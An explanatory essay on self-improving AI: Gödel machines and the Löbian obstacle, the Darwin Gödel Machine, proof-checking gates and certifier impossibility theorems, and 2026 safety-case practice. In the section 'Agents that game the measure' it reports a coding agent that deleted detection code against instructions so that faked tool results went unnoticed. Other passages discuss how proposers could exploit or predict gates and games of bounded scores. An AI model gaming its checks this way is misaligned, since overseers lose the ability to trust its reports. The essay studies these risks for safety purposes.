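The proofs start from a list of axioms, A, which the designer stores in the program. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, which inputs count as rewards, what each action costs, and the function u. They also include ordinary arithmetic, probability theory, and whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a range of possible probability distributions. The axioms also describe the initial program itself, including the searcher, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

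The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add to a proof only through fixed instructions, which prevent invalid steps in much the same way as an LCF-style kernel does. One instruction, which ordinary provers lack, reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

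Shorter proof-writing programs get a larger share of the search time. If a program with share P could find a proof in n steps, the searcher finds it in roughly n/P steps at most. This is efficient in theory, but if each extra bit of length halves the share, a 50-bit program takes about 10¹⁵ times as long as it would running alone.

The searcher stops when it proves a target theorem, which has the form

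u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t).

The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. The new program may replace everything, including the searcher, the axioms and u. It can replace u only if the machine has proved that doing so is better according to the present u.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the utility function u can be written formally and that the formal system A is consistent. Under these assumptions, any switch the machine makes after proving a target theorem is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

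The proof is short. Keeping the present program means continuing the search and perhaps switching to a better program later. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of every later rewrite the present program would make. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher would not have proved it.

Schmidhuber gives an example in which it is 8:00 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. A machine that keeps searching for the best route will be too late to buy food, so it can prove that a small rewrite, which makes it leave now and work out the route on the way, is better than further search.

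In this theorem, the new program is "globally optimal" only compared with what the present one would otherwise do, not with every possible program. An excellent rewrite that the searcher is too slow to find within its lifetime doesn't count as an alternative. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever prove a target theorem.

Consistency is also too weak a condition. The last step of the proof assumes that A does not prove a false target theorem, but a consistent A can prove one. For example, if one axiom overstates the capacity of a robot's battery, the robot might prove that a long trip is worthwhile and then run out of power halfway, even though its axioms are consistent. The theorem requires the axioms to be true, at least as far as they bear on target theorems. Schmidhuber recognises that real hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine whose theorems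 hold only with some probability.

### Where the machine needs trust

A Gödel machine acts on a target theorem once it has proved it, just as the agent A1 acts on its own proofs. It never proves that A is sound. The difficulty starts when the new program also contains a proof searcher, because the program's value then depends on rewrites whose proofs nobody has found yet.

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that a target theorem covers all reward until the end of the machine's life, so a proof of it already accounts for the effects of later rewrites. He also describes all "meta-levels" as collapsed into one, so the machine doesn't need a separate method for improving its method of improvement, and another for improving that one. His account is right about what a target theorem means, but it doesn't explain how the machine could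 prove one.

One of his own examples shows the problem. He thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. Suppose the new program uses the same axioms and differs from the old one only in searching twice as fast.

1. The new program will find some proofs that the old program would have found later.
2. It may also find proofs that the old program would never have reached, and rewrite itself because of them.
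3. To show that these extra rewrites do no harm, the old program needs reflection for A, which A cannot supply.

So the obvious argument for a faster searcher fails, and the Löbian obstacle reappears. Fallenstein and Soares reach the same conclusion about their own agent, which has a suggester and default actions. If the default is to keep using the same design at later steps, the agent is essentially a Gödel machine, and they expect the suggester to have great difficulty proving a target theorem.

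A Gödel machine may still be able to rewrite itself, because it can prove the value of some programs directly. In an environment that rewards pressing a lever, it can prove that pressing the lever forever is best, and Schmidhuber accepts that it may then delete its proof searcher. The rewrites that are easiest to justify may therefore be those that end self-improvement.

The machine may also be able to improve its problem solver without changing the searcher. Both sides of the target theorem then involve the same searcher, so doubts about A may partly cancel out. The "no fewer steps" rule in the chocolate game is similar, since it compares two programs without proving that either one wins. But a better problem solver also changes what the machine observes, and therefore what the searcher later proves, so the cancellation is not exact.

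In Schmidhuber's own, more general account of Gödel's limits, even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. One can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He does not consider this a serious drawback, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either".

The faster searcher is a counterexample to that claim. A designer who believes that A proves only truths has a good reason to approve the searcher, but the machine's axioms do not include this reason. The designer can add reflection for A, but that only starts a finite chain of trust. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its own axioms, but his example is adding theorems it has already derived, which saves time without making A stronger.

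Fallenstein and Soares offer a partial way out for goals that pay off step by step. Let a_n and d_n be the utilities, between 0 and 1, that an action and the default produce at step n, and let the weights γ_n shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The action is at least as good as the default overall exactly when, for all numbers m and k,

(γ₀a₀ + ... + γ_m a_m) + (γ_(m+1) + γ_(m+2) + ...) ≥ γ₀d₀ + ... + γ_k d_k.

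The left side assumes that the action does as well as possible after step m, and the right side ignores everything the default earns after step k. If all these numbers are rational and computable, a machine can check each case, so the target theorem becomes a universal sentence. There is an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory has reflection for the next one's universal sentences. Unlike in Herreshoff's sequence, all the theories are sound. Fallenstein and Soares state, without giving all the details, that an agent can use these theories to justify rewriting itself indefinitely.

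### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber had used tests before he turned to proofs. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which undoes a program's changes to itself unless the rate of reward has risen since. He considered proofs more powerful because measuring how well a program does over the machine's whole lifetime would use up that lifetime, so the machine could fully test only one program.

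In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to tests for a practical reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a given change to an AI system will help. For example, a new tool for running tests may hinder a coding agent whose language model is suited to a different setup, even if the tool seems useful. A proof would need axioms about how the model will respond, which nobody has.

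Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and the agents rewrite only the code around it. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
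3. It adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent can therefore enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The two benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python problems that human reviewers had judged solvable, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. All agents first attempt 10 tasks, and those that can edit code go on to about 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40 per cent and ranks in the top two then attempts 200 tasks.

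Each run had 80 rounds, and a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agents had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The table compares the first agent with the best one.

| Test | First agent (% solved) | Best agent (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0 | 38.0 |
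| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, after a run on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, after a run on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The gains are real, since they carry over to other models and tasks, though the last gain is small. The best Polyglot agent scored higher on the 50 tasks the system used to select it than on the full set, probably because an agent that ranks first among many on a small sample does so partly through luck.

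Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made all later progress harder. The archive helped because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

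### Agents that game the measure

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text. In one case it wrote that all the tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and for using real tools in every call to the model. After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as removing faked results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, against instructions. The model still invented results, but the detector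 could no longer find them.

The researchers hid the checking code from the agents, and report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it. Hiding the code did not stop the cheating entirely, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence.

Requiring proof would not have prevented the cheating. If u were the detector's score, a Gödel machine could prove that deleting the markers increases u. Schmidhuber's design keeps the machine from adopting a goal that is worse by the standards of its present one, but it cannot correct a goal the designer specified badly.

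### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, presents this as a finding on its page *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The assumption is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but the benchmarks do not test it directly.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, tries to do so. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it selects agents by a measure that covers a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which values a program partly by the rewrites it will make, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate that value from descendants that already exist. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

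Other systems let agents change more of the process. *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, describes a framework that improves itself by altering its code as it runs, without a fixed optimisation procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists it alongside Hyperagents, a newer system whose agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. This line of work continues with *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another self-improving coding agent.

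### Tests and proofs as grounds for a rewrite

A test runs the actual program with the actual language model, so it needs no axioms about either. It can therefore reveal a false assumption that a proof would rely on, such as a wrong figure for the robot's battery capacity. It can also support a rewrite when nobody knows why the rewrite works.

But the evidence from tests is limited to the cases tried. If an agent solves half of 200 tasks, its estimated success rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Rare faults are harder to exclude. An agent that does nothing harmful in 200 independent tests could still do harm in up to about 1.5 per cent of similar cases, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Ruling out the one-in-a-thousand fault rate in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example would take about 3,000 tests without a failure for every new version. These figures also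 assume that the agent will meet the same kinds of task later and has not adapted to the tests.

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody could try safely, and every later rewrite. But it establishes only the property that the designer has formalised, and only if the axioms are true. These conditions are realistic for a proof checker such as Milawa's, but not for the behaviour of a large language model. A designer can also prove a few essential properties and test for performance. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that language models and better verification tools now make it worth requiring self-modifications to come with proofs.

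The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the Löbian obstacle because none of its agents has to approve a successor, not simply because it uses tests. A separate program, which the agents cannot edit, runs the tests, maintains the archive and chooses the parents. Zhang and colleagues kept this program fixed to save computation, and suggest letting agents improve it in future. An agent that did so would change the standard for judging all later agents, and a higher score under the new standard would not show that the change was good.

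## Overseeing a system that rewrites itself: checks from outside

A system that reasons by proof can also have an outside judge, like the test program in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose the system reasons in a theory S and proposes changes to itself. An overseer, either a person or a program, admits a change only after proving in a theory V that the change is acceptable. Löb's theorem keeps S from proving reflection for S, but a different theory may be able to prove it. How much V must contain depends on the kind of change.

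### What the overseer must be able to prove

The easiest change to approve is a new rule that shortens proofs without adding theorems, like the rules in Milawa's later checkers. The overseer has to prove that every formula the new rule yields already had a proof in S. This is a claim about proofs, so V can be much weaker than S. An overseer reasoning in PA can approve a shortcut for a system that uses ZFC set theory, without believing that ZFC is consistent. V has to be 1-consistent, because the claim has the form "for every new proof there is an old proof". If the proposer also supplies a program that translates new proofs into old ones within a known number of steps, the claim becomes a universal sentence, and V only has to be consistent.

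The system may instead propose to add RFN(S) to its axioms and become S+1. For the overseer to know that each new axiom is true, V must prove RFN(S). A consistent S cannot prove it, but S+1 can do so trivially, because RFN(S) is among its axioms. However, the system will also prove things in S+1 that the overseer never sees. To know that these are true, the overseer needs RFN(S+1), which S+1 is too weak to prove.

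V can come from outside the progression that contains S. For example, if a system starts with PA, its overseer can use CT, which has a truth predicate and proves that every theorem of PA is true. CT then proves that every axiom in RFN(PA) is true and, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of PA+1 is true. The same argument works for PA+2 and each later finite stage, so this overseer can approve any finite number of these changes, but not a change that adds reflection for CT.

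A change to the checker itself is harder to judge, because the checker may decide which later changes go through. Suppose the overseer wants some property P to last. P might be that the system's code cannot overwrite a certain file and still contains this same checker. The new checker admits a later change only with a proof, in some theory G, that the change preserves P. The overseer can then argue as follows:

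1. P holds when the new checker starts work.
2. For every change that the checker admits, G proves that the change preserves P.
3. If G proves that a change preserves P, then it does preserve P.
4. So P holds after any number of changes, by induction.

V can supply line 3 if it proves reflection for G, as G+1 does. But the overseer may want to step back and let the system apply the overseer's own standard, so that G is V. Line 3 is then reflection for V, and by Löb's theorem V proves it only if V already proves that every possible change preserves P. The overseer then faces the same problem as the agent A1, which wanted to build a successor that reasons in A1's own theory.

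| Proposed change | What the overseer must prove in V | Can V be S? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that adds no theorems | Every formula the rule yields already has a proof in S | Yes |
| RFN(S) as new axioms | The new axioms are true and, to cover unseen proofs, so is everything S+1 proves | No, if S is consistent |
| A checker that admits later changes on proofs in G | Every change that G proves safe is safe | Only if S proves reflection for G |

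Milawa's own logic was enough to approve each switch to a new checker, but proving that its kernel accepts only true statements required the stronger logic of HOL4.

The overseer's approvals are only as reliable as V. Trusting them all means assuming that whenever V proves a change acceptable, it is acceptable. This assumption is an instance of reflection for V. A second overseer could prove it in V+1, but someone would then have to vouch for V+1. V may also need strengthening, because a system that keeps adding reflection can reach a theory as strong as V, and the overseer then cannot approve the next step. At some point people have to accept a theory without a proof from one they trust more, perhaps because of the informal soundness argument. An outside overseer is still worth having, since people can choose V, study it for years and keep the system from editing it.

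### A gate for a self-modifying interpreter

Amin describes a working gate of this kind for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Since the 1980s, researchers have built "reflective towers", in which one interpreter runs the user's program, a second runs the first, and so on. A program in such a tower can alter the interpreter that is running it.

Unrestricted access of this kind makes programs very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in one setting that two programs remain interchangeable only if they are identical except for their variable names. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, had a similar problem, because its rules of thumb produced new ones and nothing ensured that these were sound. Amin argues that researchers gave up on such systems because they had no practical way to check the modifications.

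Her design has three components:

- The substrate is the system that undergoes modification, here a tower of interpreters.
- The gate is a small mechanical check that every modification has to pass.
- The proposer supplies a modification together with the evidence the gate requires. It can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

The user's program runs at level 0. Level 1 stores a function called base-apply, which determines what happens when the user's program applies something to its inputs. Ordinarily a number cannot stand in the place of a function, so (2 3 4) has no value. Amin's example gives it one:

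1. The program at level 0 asks level 1 to replace base-apply with a version that treats a number in first position as an instruction to multiply.
2. The proposer attaches a proof, written for the Lean prover, that the altered interpreter is a conservative extension of the original. For interpreters, this means roughly that every program that already had a result keeps it.
3. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and the gate installs the new base-apply.
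4. (2 3 4) now evaluates to 24, the product of the three numbers, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3.

A second proposal would wrap the interpreter in code that doubles every numerical result. The expression (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so the altered interpreter is not a conservative extension, and no valid proof can show that it is. The gate rejects the change before it can affect any running program.

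If each admitted change preserves all existing results, so does any series of them, and the interpreter always remains a conservative extension of the original. An overseer can approve such changes without proving that the new results are useful or sensible. The policy would also allow a change that makes (2 3 4) evaluate to 9, the sum of the numbers, provided the expression had no value before.

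The gate's policy can also be changed, but no gate controls changes to its own policy. The gate between levels 0 and 1 reads its policy from data stored at the level above. A program can propose changes to that data only through the gate one level up, whose own policy is stored one level higher still. A program could therefore try to get the doubling wrapper admitted by relaxing the policy that excludes it, but the gate above would have to admit the relaxed policy first.

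This arrangement moves the problem upwards, because the guarantee at level 0 now depends on the policies at every level above it. But the proof checker stays outside the tower. A program can propose new policies but not a new Lean kernel, so the most difficult of the three kinds of change never comes up. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of iterated reflection and a theory of which substrates and gates are incompatible in principle.

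### No program can recognise every improvement

Amin's gate enforces a policy that someone chose in advance. An overseer might prefer a gate that admits every change that makes the system better and refuses all others. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program can do this for all possible systems and changes. Their definitions are as follows:

- The score J(p) of a program p is 1 if p, run on the input 0, halts and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0.
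- A program q is a strict improvement on p if J(q) > J(p).
- A certifier is a program that takes any two programs p and q and always halts with the answer "accept" or "reject".
- A certifier is sound if it accepts q only when q is a strict improvement on p.
- A certifier is complete if it accepts q whenever q is a strict improvement on p.

The theorem is that no certifier is both sound and complete. Suppose there were one, and let p be a program that simply outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. A program can refer to its own code, as in Turing's completeness proof, so there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

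1. It runs the certifier on p and q.
2. If the certifier accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the certifier rejects, q outputs 1.

The certifier always halts, so q does too. If the certifier accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so it has accepted a program that is no improvement. If it rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so it has rejected a real improvement. The certifier is therefore either unsound or incomplete.

This proof uses a simple score, but the argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. One example is the expected reward of an agent interacting with an environment.

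Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. They regard this candidate as the formal counterpart of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator. They also checked their three main theorems in Lean.

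The same trick defeats a gate that receives a program generating a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement from the list if there is one, even if the gate can read the generator's code. Suppose the list starts with a program q that outputs 0 if the gate returns q and 1 if it does not, and every other entry is p. If the gate returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate does not return q, then q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the gate has missed it.

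Randomizing the gate does not help either. Suppose a gate uses coin tosses and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. A deterministic program could simulate every possible series of tosses and take the majority answer, and would then be a sound and complete certifier. Keeping the gate secret can stop a particular proposer from constructing q, but the gate still fails on q, and a proposer that sees which changes pass can learn to predict the gate.

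The theorems assume that the gate is a program, so they place no limit on a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues note this and take it as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the absence of this limit is not evidence that people recognise improvements reliably. And if a person's judgments follow some program that always gives an answer, as mechanists about the mind believe, the theorems apply to that program too.

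### Restricted certifiers

An overseer needs soundness more than completeness, because refusing a good change usually does less harm than admitting a bad one. Soundness alone is trivial, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful gate accepts q only with a proof, in a fixed theory V, that J(q) > J(p). The Gödel machine works this way. Such a gate always misses infinitely many improvements. A machine can list all the pairs of programs for which V has a proof, but it cannot list all the pairs in which q improves on p, because that would require listing every program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, adding them by hand would complete the list, which is impossible.

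Moser and colleagues call this gate sound by construction, assuming that the proof system is sound. For their score, V has to be 1-consistent, but V cannot prove that it is, nor can it prove that the gate is sound. If p and q are both programs that output 0, soundness implies that V does not prove the false sentence J(q) > J(p), so if V proved the gate sound, it would also prove Con(V). The overseer therefore faces two separate limits, since the gate has to miss some improvements and V cannot prove that every change the gate accepts is an improvement.

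Moser and colleagues also recover both guarantees by limiting time. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and let the gate consider a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The gate can then run everything and compare the results. It never accepts a program that fails to raise J_T, and it finds an improvement in J_T if the proposals include one. The self-referential candidate no longer works because it has to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

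Computing a score exactly requires more restrictions when the agent acts in an environment. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of moves, and a time limit for each move. The probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions. If they are arbitrary real numbers, a program may be unable to tell whether one score is higher than another or equal to it. The gate can then accept a change only if an approximation shows that the new score is higher by a clear margin.

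Even where these conditions hold, the guarantees cover J_T, not the score the designer cares about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises J_T and lowers that score. For example, suppose there are six tasks, each with a time limit. The first program solves all six, but too slowly for any to count toward J_T. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but makes it fail on another.

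| Program | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Failed | Solved at all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and the final program solves half as many tasks as the original. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. They do not establish how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

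### How far the theorems reach

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. In the earlier example, the property P was that the system's code cannot overwrite a certain file and keeps the same checker. A system with this property could still send the file's contents to a stranger. The overseer has to think of such cases and rule them out in P, and no theorem of V establishes that the list of cases is complete.

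It is unclear what the theory S would be for the large neural networks behind current AI systems. Such a network consists of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down axioms for it, and its statements are not the theorems of any known set of rules, so there is no RFN(S) for an overseer to prove or for the network to adopt. A language model can also contradict itself in two conversations and still answer most questions correctly, whereas an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

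An overseer can still treat the network as a program. Given the weights, an input and a limit on the length of the output, the computation is finite, and Peano arithmetic (PA) can reproduce it. A statement such as "the network produces no output with property Q on any input of this length" is an ordinary claim about numbers, and Löb's theorem does not prevent V from proving it. The practical obstacles are the size of the calculation and the lack of a formula Q that captures harmful behaviour.

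The theorem about certifiers applies more widely than Löb's theorem because it requires only programs, not axioms. Moser and colleagues consider agents that combine a trained model with code and can run for an unlimited time. But developers evaluate such agents with time limits and a finite number of candidates. In this bounded setting, the main danger is that the measured score may differ from the intended one.

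Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply directly to formal checkers such as Lean's kernel, including when a language model writes the proofs, but they apply to the model itself only by analogy. For example, a model's claim to be reliable is weak evidence that it is, since an unreliable model could make the same claim, just as an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. This conclusion rests on ordinary reasoning about evidence, not on Gödel's theorem.

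### Safety cases for training

In 2026, people still decide whether a new AI model replaces an old one. OpenAI said in a September statement, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

For these decisions, OpenAI has turned to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case may include proofs, but it can also rest on tests, measurements and expert judgment.

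OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It says developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

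The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed measures. Developers should:

- penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested;
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it;
- use versions of the model from the training run itself to look for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works;
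- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards;
- monitor agents as they work, with a system that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that they also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. While praising the list, thezvi doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

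By November OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company writes that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, a model's disposition to act as its developers intend. It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses. It restructured these safeguards after a July 2026 incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, from which it concluded that sandboxes alone are not enough.

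Critics question whether safety cases are adequate for advanced AI. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, claims that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgments and to face strong pressure to approve. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that applying these steps to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved questions from agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents. A system that rewrites itself is a hard case because the engineer has to decide whether the boundary includes every later version.

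OpenAI has also brought in independent assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but if a finding rests on conversations with employees, OpenAI must first confirm it formally or Apollo must establish it independently.
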